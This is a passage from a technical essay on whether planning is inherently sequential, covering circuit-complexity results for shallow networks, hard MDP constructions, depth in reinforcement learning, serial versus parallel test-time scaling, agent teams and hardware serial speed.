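Recurrent networks also gain depth by reading the input one token at a time and carrying a hidden state from each token to the next. For the five rooms, the hidden state only has to record which of the 120 arrangements is current. State-space models also carry a hidden state, but they update it linearly, so a parallel scan can combine many steps at once, as it does for the costs of a fixed policy. This makes them fast to run, but it also keeps the main families in TC0. A transformer can gain depth by repeating the same layers, and about $\log n$ repetitions are enough for the five rooms.

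Diffusion models start with random noise and gradually remove it over a sequence of passes, sometimes hundreds. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra passes add little computational power when each one is in TC0. As the number of passes $T$ grows, the error from using finitely many passes shrinks roughly like $d/T$, where $d$ measures the dimension of the set of possible outputs. If $d$ is fixed, a fixed number of passes already gives the right answer more than half the time, and further passes only refine it. A majority vote over many copies with well-chosen random numbers then removes the remaining errors in constant depth, although finding those numbers may take exponentially long.

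The theorem applies only to a network that has learned to remove noise accurately. Liu and colleagues point out that a network trained for some other purpose could use the same loop to run any program. The theorem also doesn't cover outputs whose dimension grows quickly with the problem, so it can apply to a diffusion model that outputs a single decision but may not apply to one that outputs a whole plan of $n$ decisions.

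### Which separations are still unproved

Every claim here that a shallow network can't do something in P depends on an unproved assumption. The weakest of these assumptions is TC0 ≠ P, which follows from NC ≠ P but could be true even if NC = P.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls it a central open problem to prove that some explicit problem needs TC0 circuits of more than polynomial size. No one has proved strong lower bounds even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates, which generalise majority gates.

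The circuit results of autumn 2026 concern other models of computation. In October, OpenAI found a function for which depth-three circuits of AND and OR gates must be larger than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for every constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), which strengthens later work on the same question, this broke a four-decade-old barrier. Such circuits belong to the class AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Lower bounds for AC0 don't carry over to neural networks, because a few standard network units can imitate a majority gate. The November lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which Aaronson describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), concern arithmetic operations.

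As of early December 2026, nobody had announced a proof that TC0 ≠ P. In his December 3 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow uses neural networks to explain why the related question of P versus NP is so hard. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that no set of weights lets a neural network find large groups of mutual friends. Such a proof would also imply that TC0 ≠ NP, but not that TC0 ≠ P.

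### An easy policy with a hard value

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Feng and Zhong asked which parts of a planning problem a shallow network can represent. They built MDPs in which the state contains a logic circuit of $n$ gates and a list that marks each gate as true, false or unknown. Every gate starts as unknown. On each step the planner picks a gate, and if the gate's inputs are known, the environment fills in its value. With the rewards restated as costs, the final cost is 0 if the output gate is marked true and 1 otherwise.

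One optimal policy picks any unknown gate that is an input or whose inputs are known. A constant-depth circuit can check all the gates at once, so this policy is in AC0, as are the rules for costs and next states. But computing the value of the starting state is P-complete, because that value is 0 if the encoded circuit outputs true and 1 if it outputs false. Feng and Zhong conclude that a network with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the model and the optimal policy but, assuming TC0 ≠ P, cannot represent the optimal value.

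(Their formula actually gives a reward on every step after the output is known to be true, while their explanation describes a maximum reward of 1. With a reward on every step, the planner would have to avoid gates that don't affect the output, and finding those is not in AC0. Paying only at the end avoids the difficulty.)

The policy is easy to compute because the environment does the long computation. Each decision takes constant depth, but following the policy for $n$ steps evaluates up to $n$ gates in sequence. Choosing the best actions also doesn't require determining whether the circuit outputs true, since the output affects the value of the optimal policy but not which actions are best.

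Feng and Zhong also give MDPs in which the optimal policy is hard to compute. The planner sees a logical formula and can either give up, for a penalty of ½, or set the variables one at a time, with a penalty of 1 if the formula ends up false. It should set the variables only if some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding this is NP-complete, so even polynomially many tokens of reasoning would not be enough in general unless P = NP.

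Feng and Zhong suggest a hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, the policy is harder, and the value is hardest. The hierarchy doesn't hold for every MDP. For example, they mention problems with complicated transitions but no rewards, where every value is zero. They also fitted networks with two or three layers of 16 units to data from four simulated robotics tasks, and report errors that agree with the hierarchy. These experiments test how easily small networks can approximate each part, but would provide little evidence about the limits of constant depth.

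### A first decision that is hard even to approximate

Liu and colleagues construct deterministic MDPs in which the policy itself is inherently sequential. The planner sees a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, along with its inputs, and a separate chain of $k$ gates that all output true. It selects one gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the other one disappears. It may then select more gates, one per step. At the end, if every selected gate outputs true, the planner receives a payment equal to the depth of the deepest one. If any selected gate is false, it receives nothing. (A payment is a negative cost.)

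Let $D$ be the depth of the deepest true gate in the circuit. The planner can get a reward of $k$ from the chain or $D$ from the circuit, so it must decide which is larger before it has the value of any gate.

Even a rough estimate of $D$ is hard to compute in parallel. A circuit of 1,000 gates can feed its output into a chain of 99,000 more, each of which passes on the value it receives. $D$ is then at least 99,000 if the circuit's output is true and at most 1,000 if it is false. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that approximating $D$ within any constant factor is P-complete.

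A good policy would provide such an estimate. Suppose a policy always earned at least half of the largest possible payment, and that $D = 100$. It would have to choose the circuit over a chain of 32 gates, because 32 is less than half of 100, but it would have to choose a chain of 256 gates over the circuit. We can test chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in parallel, and the longest one the policy rejects must have 32, 64 or 128 gates. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, 11 tests are enough.

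The theorem of Liu and colleagues therefore states that, if NC ≠ P, no parallel method can guarantee

$$\text{payment earned} \;\ge\; \varepsilon \cdot \text{largest possible payment}$$

in all these MDPs, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem covers every method in NC, including networks much deeper than those with a constant number of layers. It also rules out approximating the optimal values within a constant factor. With a small change to the circuits, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the horizon.

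This doesn't contradict Feng and Zhong's result. Their environment reveals the gates' values as the planner acts, whereas the planner here must commit before seeing any of them. If Feng and Zhong's planner could give up at the start for a fee of ½, its first decision would also be P-complete, because the right choice would depend on whether the circuit evaluates to true.

Both constructions use succinct, deterministic MDPs. With 50 gates, Feng and Zhong's list of known values can take $3^{50}$ forms, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, and the planner in the other construction can select any of $2^{50}$ sets of gates. Doubling would solve both in NC if the input were the full table, so the difficulty comes from the short description. The hardness in the 1987 theorem depends on chance and holds even without a short description.

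### Policies computed in advance

Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to networks that a simple program can generate for each input length. Training isn't limited to such programs. A long sequential computation can find a policy once and store it in the network's weights, and the network can then apply it in shallow passes.

A network can always store a precomputed policy for a fixed explicit MDP, provided it has room for the table. With a million states and ten possible decisions, a policy that doesn't depend on the time step takes four bits per state, or half a megabyte. A circuit can compare the current state with all million entries at once and output the matching decision in constant depth. Value iteration may have needed thousands of sequential steps to find that decision, but the network doesn't have to repeat them. If the costs or probabilities change, the stored policy may no longer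 be optimal, and the planner has to do the long computation again.

For the administrator with 100 machines, a full policy table would take about $10^{30}$ bytes. Some policies have much shorter descriptions. If the machines were identical and each affected all the others equally, only the number of failed machines would matter, and a table of 101 entries would be enough. But most possible policies have no description much shorter than the full table. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible policies.

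The same distinction applies to the circuit MDPs. For one circuit and chain, a planner can compute the best gate beforehand and store its number. But there are more than $10^{300}$ ways to wire a circuit of 100 gates, so a network that handles all of them can't use a table. It would need a general rule that fits in polynomially many weights and runs in few layers. The theorem doesn't exclude such a rule if finding the weights takes a very long time. Most complexity theorists expect that none exists, but this is a stronger assumption than NC ≠ P.

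A program can also combine a stored policy with fresh computation. Liu and colleagues present data from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson showing that, at every level of training, programs for the board game Hex played better when they searched more positions before each move. Only programs that searched played perfectly. But the number of positions measures total work, and a computer can examine some positions in parallel, so this is not direct evidence that Hex requires more depth.

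### Depth and width in reinforcement learning

Networks in reinforcement learning have usually been shallow, with about two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones to move simulated robots to given goals, without demonstrations or rewards. Their critic network learns to recognise which later states belong to the same run as a given state and action. Their actor network learns to choose actions that the critic associates with reaching the goal.

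The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times higher than the usual four-layer networks at manipulating objects, and more than 50 times higher on tasks with a humanoid robot. The improvement often came in jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze.

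Width helped less than depth. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared the two, eight-layer networks of width 256 beat the widest four-layer networks. For the humanoid, Liu and colleagues give the width of the losing network as 4,096, while Wang and colleagues mention 2,048 in their caption. A hidden layer of width $w$ has about $w^2$ weights, so if the width was 4,096, the deeper network won with less than 1% of the weights, about half a million compared with 67 million.

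Liu and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain this result, since a critic that is too shallow can lead to very poor decisions. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't exactly apply to an actor that only approximately follows its critic. The theorem also applies equally to four layers and eight, because both are constant depths. The experiments show that depth helped these networks, but not that the tasks are inherently sequential.

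Other results suggest that the benefit of depth depends heavily on the training method. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face planting to parkour* reports that traditional reinforcement learning methods did not benefit from more layers in the team's experiments. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes contrastive RL, the method that Wang and colleagues used, as the main goal-reaching method known to improve consistently with depth. If the tasks only required long computations, we would expect depth to help other methods too, unless something else limited them.

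The depth a task seems to require can also shrink. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) changed contrastive RL to learn from sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On the hardest ant maze, two layers then did about as well as 16 with the original method. On the humanoid task, action sequences still helped in deeper networks, so they don't simply replace depth. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with learned connections between layers matched or beat a standard 64-layer network in the same kind of goal-reaching task, which suggests that many of the standard network's layers contributed little.

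*The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that transformer language models should be wider rather than deeper. It measures how well a network predicts text on average, and a model could do well on that measure but still fail on the rare inputs that need a long computation.

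## Does the theorem limit agents that grow by adding parallel hardware?

AI companies add computing power mainly by buying more processors. They use many of these to run agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps. If planning is inherently sequential, this growth may do less and less for an agent's ability to plan. The closest published argument is the Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues. It holds that for many important problems in machine learning, including sequential decisions, more parallel computation is not enough without more serial computation. For planning, the argument needs six premises:

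1. Acting capably requires solving MDPs.
2. The MDPs that agents meet are as hard as the worst cases.
3. Near-optimal plans are not good enough.
4. NC differs from P.
5. The problems are large enough for asymptotic growth rates to matter.
6. Serial speed, the speed of a single chain of operations, grows slowly.

The conclusion is that parallel hardware alone yields diminishing gains in planning.

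The evidence that NC differs from P is good, although nobody had proved it as of December 2026. The other premises concern agents, their tasks and their hardware, so complexity theory can't establish them.

### Acting without solving the MDP

An agent can act well without working out a plan. In Feng and Zhong's circuit MDPs, a constant-depth policy is optimal because the environment does the long computation. In other cases, training does that computation in advance and stores the policy in the network's weights.

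Stored policies are less useful to an agent that has to handle unfamiliar problems. If every problem contains a new circuit, finding even a roughly good first decision can be inherently sequential. Training is also sequential, because each step updates the weights that the previous one produced. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a language model on programming problems. Once its answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 graphics processors. At that rate, 500 steps would take 83 days. More processors could shorten a step, but the model would still have to write each answer one token at a time, which takes 33 minutes for 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second.

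Many practical problems have too many states to list, and for these the total work may matter more than the depth. Liu and colleagues accept that exponential computation, rather than serial computation, is the main obstacle for problems beyond P. For example, the sampling planner for 100 machines has about a thousand branches for every day of lookahead, so ten times as many processors let it look only a third of a day further ahead. A single processor running ten times faster would gain no more, so diminishing returns alone don't show that an agent lacks serial speed.

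### Hard cases, rough plans and problem size

Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to distinguish wide problems from deep ones. A player can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more helpers. P-completeness implies that some planning problems are like the hard puzzle, but not that such problems are common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm may handle most cases that arise in practice.

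Their best reason to expect hard cases comes from physics. An agent has to predict what the world will do, and this can require sequential computation even when the agent has nothing to decide. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can carry out any computation, so a fast parallel method that always predicted their positions would imply NC = P. But the balls must start in a very special arrangement to do this. In an ordinary game, small errors in measuring the balls usually ruin a long prediction well before the amount of computation becomes a problem.

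Whether near-optimal plans are good enough depends on the task. A factory owner can accept a maintenance plan that costs 1% too much, and such plans are easy to find in parallel if the effective horizon is short. Designers can also shorten the horizon. Liu and colleagues mention learning methods that count rewards over a limited number of steps and still work well.

But a mathematical proof with one false step may be worthless, and Zhang and colleagues gave a program no credit if it failed a single test. Proofs and programs therefore best support the premise that near-optimal answers are not enough. However, they are also unusually easy to check, which makes them good candidates for parallel search.

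A larger problem can make parallel hardware more or less useful. Adding states lets value iteration use more processors effectively, but longer chains of dependent steps reduce the benefit, and agents take on longer tasks as they improve. The speedup available depends on the ratio of work to depth, which the number of states alone doesn't determine.

### Longer chains or more attempts

Experiments with language models give some idea of how often tasks need long chains of reasoning. Researchers give a model a fixed number of tokens to use either on one long chain or on several shorter attempts. With majority voting, the most common answer among the attempts becomes the final answer.

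A long chain helps if the model can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. An attempt without corrections succeeds with probability $0.9^{200}$, so one success takes about 1.4 billion independent attempts on average. A model that checks every step and repeats the failed ones needs about 222 step attempts on average, made one after another. A 50-step solution takes about 194 independent attempts on average without corrections. Parallel attempts can therefore replace a short chain much more easily than a long one.

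Something similar happens in practice. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens, then compared longer chains with majority voting on mathematics problems. At equal token budgets, voting was almost always worse, though it improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. The voting comparison used only one random seed. Longer chains also had diminishing returns, since each doubling of length raised accuracy by about the same amount.

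A longer chain may also help for reasons unrelated to depth. In one of their examples, with 512 tokens, the model adds 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which leads to the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it gets the correct sum, 291,600. A majority vote over several short attempts might also have corrected this error.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples. To make it reason for longer, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". Liu and colleagues cite the *s1* results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, as evidence that longer chains beat voting. But the voting results came from the original model, before the extra training, so the comparison mixes the effect of longer chains with that of training. Without forced extra reasoning, the trained model scored 56.6%,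 compared with 49.0% for the original. Forcing raised the trained model's score to 59.6%, a gain of about six questions.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared successive refinement with parallel voting, using the same model for both. With budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, refinement scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher. These questions may not be the best test of depth, though. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found a smaller gap between short and long solutions on GPQA than on competition mathematics.

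Some evidence favors parallel sampling instead. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting beat both successive revisions and a mixture of the two on mathematics and science questions, though it ran the sequential methods only once because of the cost. The conflicting results may partly reflect how models use the extra steps. A model that has learned to use a long chain of reasoning can find its errors, while one that merely rewrites its answer may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

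Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 456 difficult programming problems. In the parallel version, the model wrote up to 16 independent programs and judged which was best. In the sequential version, it judged its program, used the criticism to write a new one, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. The approximate results were:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
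| one attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| successive revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
| successive revisions | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel threads of revisions | 7.6 million | 61% |

At an equal budget of 160,000 tokens, revisions beat parallel attempts by four points, but the parallel attempts finish sooner because they run at the same time. The last two rows are a better comparison for measuring what extra hardware adds. Each of the 16 threads uses about 475,000 tokens, so running them all at once takes roughly as long as running one. Using 16 times the hardware raised the share of solved problems from 55% to 61%. Further revisions had stopped helping by then, so the single thread was not limited by the length of its chain.

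*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that few such comparisons include the computation used to choose or check answers, and that most count tokens or operations rather than money. *UniT* (2026), for example, found that four successive versions of an image did as well as the best of ten independent ones, but it excluded the computation used for selection for both methods.

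### Search in Hex

Earlier evidence came from the board game Hex, where Jones (2021) showed that programs could make up for less training by searching more before each move. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended the experiments and reports that for weak programs, about 40 times as much search could replace ten times as much training. Near perfect play, search became more valuable, and about 13 times as much could replace 40 times as much training. But search was measured in positions, so these figures describe work rather than depth.

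### Teams of agents

An agent can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measure such teams in a way that matches the distinction between work and depth. Let $N_M$ be the number of steps that the main agent takes, and let $N_{g,i}$ be the number that assistant $i$ takes in the $g$-th round of delegation. The work is the sum of all these steps. The critical path, which corresponds to depth, is

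$$N_M + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i},$$

because the main agent has to wait for the slowest assistant in each round.

Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and delegates once to four assistants, who take 5, 5, 5 and 30 steps. The work is 55 steps and the critical path is 40, a speedup of about 1.4. If the main agent adds ten more assistants with 5 steps each, the work rises to 105 steps and the calculated speedup to 2.6, but the task still takes 40 steps. A high speedup can therefore mean the team is doing unnecessary work, so Wu and colleagues report it alongside accuracy, the critical path and total tokens.

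Training can shorten the critical path by improving coordination, without adding hardware. Wu and colleagues trained the main agent and its assistants together, and varied how much credit each assistant got for the team's result. On a web-research benchmark, this reduced the critical path by 24.5% and raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points, compared with giving every assistant the same credit.

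Large teams have become practical. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists up to 100 assistants and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and up to 300 assistants and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. Divided evenly among 300 assistants, 4,000 steps is about 13 each, so these teams run many assistants in parallel for relatively few steps each.

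Adding agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and total computation. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a game that required planning a sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

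This result supports the argument from P-completeness less than it appears to, because the total computation budget was fixed. Each member of a team had less computation than the single agent, and the team spent part of its budget on messages. An agent that kept its full budget when others joined could ignore them and do no worse. The experiment shows that dividing a budget among agents can hurt performance, but it doesn't show what happens when a company adds hardware.

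Kim and colleagues also measured how much teams amplified errors. The factor was 17.2 for teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results. Checking therefore affects how useful additional agents are, even when the task splits easily.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A result from September 2026 counts strongly against a simple version of the argument. An OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working in parallel and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

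The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages. If they shared the work evenly, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their approach after hearing about their progress. OpenAI denies having seen their work but says that rumours of a solution prompted the effort. If the agents started with a useful hint, the result is weaker evidence of what 10,000 agents can find on their own.

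Proof search spreads well over many workers because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. OpenAI's system also wrote the proof in Lean, which, as Scientific American notes, all but guarantees its correctness. Suppose a proof attempt takes one day and succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000. A single worker needs 1,000 days on average. A thousand workers together have a 63% chance of success each day, so they need about 1.6 days on average. The workers don't have to communicate, and failed attempts do no harm because the checker rejects them.

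With 10,000 workers, at least one almost certainly succeeds on the first day. Adding more can't make the search any faster, because a successful attempt still takes a day.

The circuit value problem has the same difference between finding a solution and checking one. If someone writes down a value for every gate, a parallel machine can check all the gates at once, since each check involves only a gate and its inputs. Computing the values is P-complete. A parallel machine could guess them instead, but 1,000 gates have $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of values. Fast checking makes parallel search effective only when good guesses are reasonably common.

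Epoch AI had already singled out such tasks in 2023. It estimated that where results are easy to check and failures do little harm, using 100,000 to a million times as much computation at run time could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. It had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. For most language tasks, it expected extra run-time computation to be useful only up to 10 to 100 times the usual amount, which would replace about ten times as much training.

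When checking is unreliable, many of the gains disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing among eight attempts with a perfect checker would have solved about 54% of their programming problems, while choosing by the model's own judgments solved 48%. With 256 attempts by a related version of the model, a perfect checker would have brought the figure to 73%, compared with the 61% that their full system achieved.

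The Navier–Stokes search also had serial chains, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. Their success led OpenAI to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. After each group had found useful ideas, OpenAI collected the most useful ones and passed them to the other groups. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours after the proof was complete.

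OpenAI doesn't report running the same search with fewer or more agents, so we can't tell from the result how the time depends on the number of agents. It does show that a very large team of agents can solve, in less than a week, a problem that had been open for about 90 years. If a difficult task has enough promising directions and a reliable way to check solutions, adding parallel hardware may keep helping far beyond the amount anyone has used so far.

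### Faster minds and more minds

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two ways a system could greatly exceed human abilities by adding speed or numbers. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems whose parts different members can solve in parallel and check independently.

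In complexity theory, one fast processor with enough memory can do everything that many slower ones can, if both systems perform the same total number of operations per second. For example, a processor that runs 10,000 times faster than an ordinary one can imitate 10,000 ordinary processors by doing one step for each in turn. It can also finish a long chain of dependent operations 10,000 times sooner than an ordinary processor, which 10,000 ordinary processors working together generally can't. This advantage disappears when both systems have to wait for something outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment.

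Economists describe the difference with a formula. In a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers $L$ as

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Making every researcher ten times faster would speed up discovery tenfold if nothing else slowed them down. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it would take 100 times as many researchers to achieve the same.

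Tom Davidson used $\lambda = 0.7$ in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance. At that value, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher are equivalent to a speedup of about 630, compared with 100 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

Such values depend heavily on judgment. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Duplicated work could be one reason, but the remaining ideas may also have become harder to find. AI copies might duplicate more work than human researchers do, because they have the same training, or less, because they can share results more quickly.

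Under the economic formula, enough copies can match any speedup as long as $\lambda$ is above 0, whereas in complexity theory, depth sets a minimum time that no number of copies can reduce. We can't learn from complexity theory how deep scientific research is. The formula may therefore describe a team of 100 well and still overestimate the speedup from a team of a billion.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a related substitution, in which ten times as much computation at run time often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. This figure comes from experiments, including those with Hex, rather than from complexity theory or growth economics. It doesn't distinguish between longer chains and more attempts, so it can't serve as an estimate of $\lambda$.

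### How fast serial speed grows

For decades, processors became faster as well as more numerous. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 33 million cycles per second in 1990 and 3.8 billion in 2004, more than a hundredfold increase. In 2024, the fastest reached 6.2 billion, only 1.6 times the 2004 figure, because engineers could no longer raise the clock speed much without the chips overheating. Processors also got more done in each cycle, so the speed of a single program grew faster than the clock speed, but still much more slowly than before.

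Graphics processors show the contrast more clearly. Nvidia's P100 chip, from 2016, ran at up to 1.48 billion cycles per second and performed about 21 trillion low-precision operations per second. The H100, from 2022, ran at 1.83 billion cycles per second and performed about 989 trillion of these operations per second. Its throughput was 47 times as high but its clock was only 24% faster, so most of the improvement came from doing more operations at once.

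Delays in moving data have also fallen slowly. In 2004, the computer scientist David Patterson compared several generations of processors, memory, networks and disks. In the time it took data transfer rates to double, delays improved by a factor of at most about 1.4. The speed of light also limits how short these delays can get. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip.

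However, adding chips can increase a language model's serial speed even if clock speed stays the same. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, and several chips can share this task. Suppose a model has 300 gigabytes of weights and each chip reads 3 terabytes per second. One chip, if it could hold all the weights, would need 100 milliseconds per token. A hundred chips would need one millisecond to read the weights, plus almost another millisecond if they exchange results twice in each of 96 layers at 5 microseconds per exchange. The model would then generate about 510 tokens per second instead of 10.

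With 10,000 chips, the reading takes almost no time, but the exchanges still take nearly a millisecond. The speed can only double again, to about 1,030 tokens per second, even if the exchanges don't slow down as the number of chips grows. Adding parallel hardware can therefore speed up a serial chain a lot at first, but further additions barely help. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors with less delay, and mention very large chips that keep more data close to the processors.

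Software can shorten the wait by guessing. For example, a small model can propose the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in one pass. *Speculative Monte-Carlo Tree Search* applies a similar idea to board games. It predicts the next move from a partly finished search and starts the next search from that position. In its experiments, only 20% of search results changed after half of the simulations, so most early guesses were right.

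Guessing works much less well when the next step is hard to predict. In a circuit with no structure to exploit, a million processors could try every combination of values for the next 20 gates at once and keep the one that passes the checks. A billion processors could do this for only the next 30 gates.
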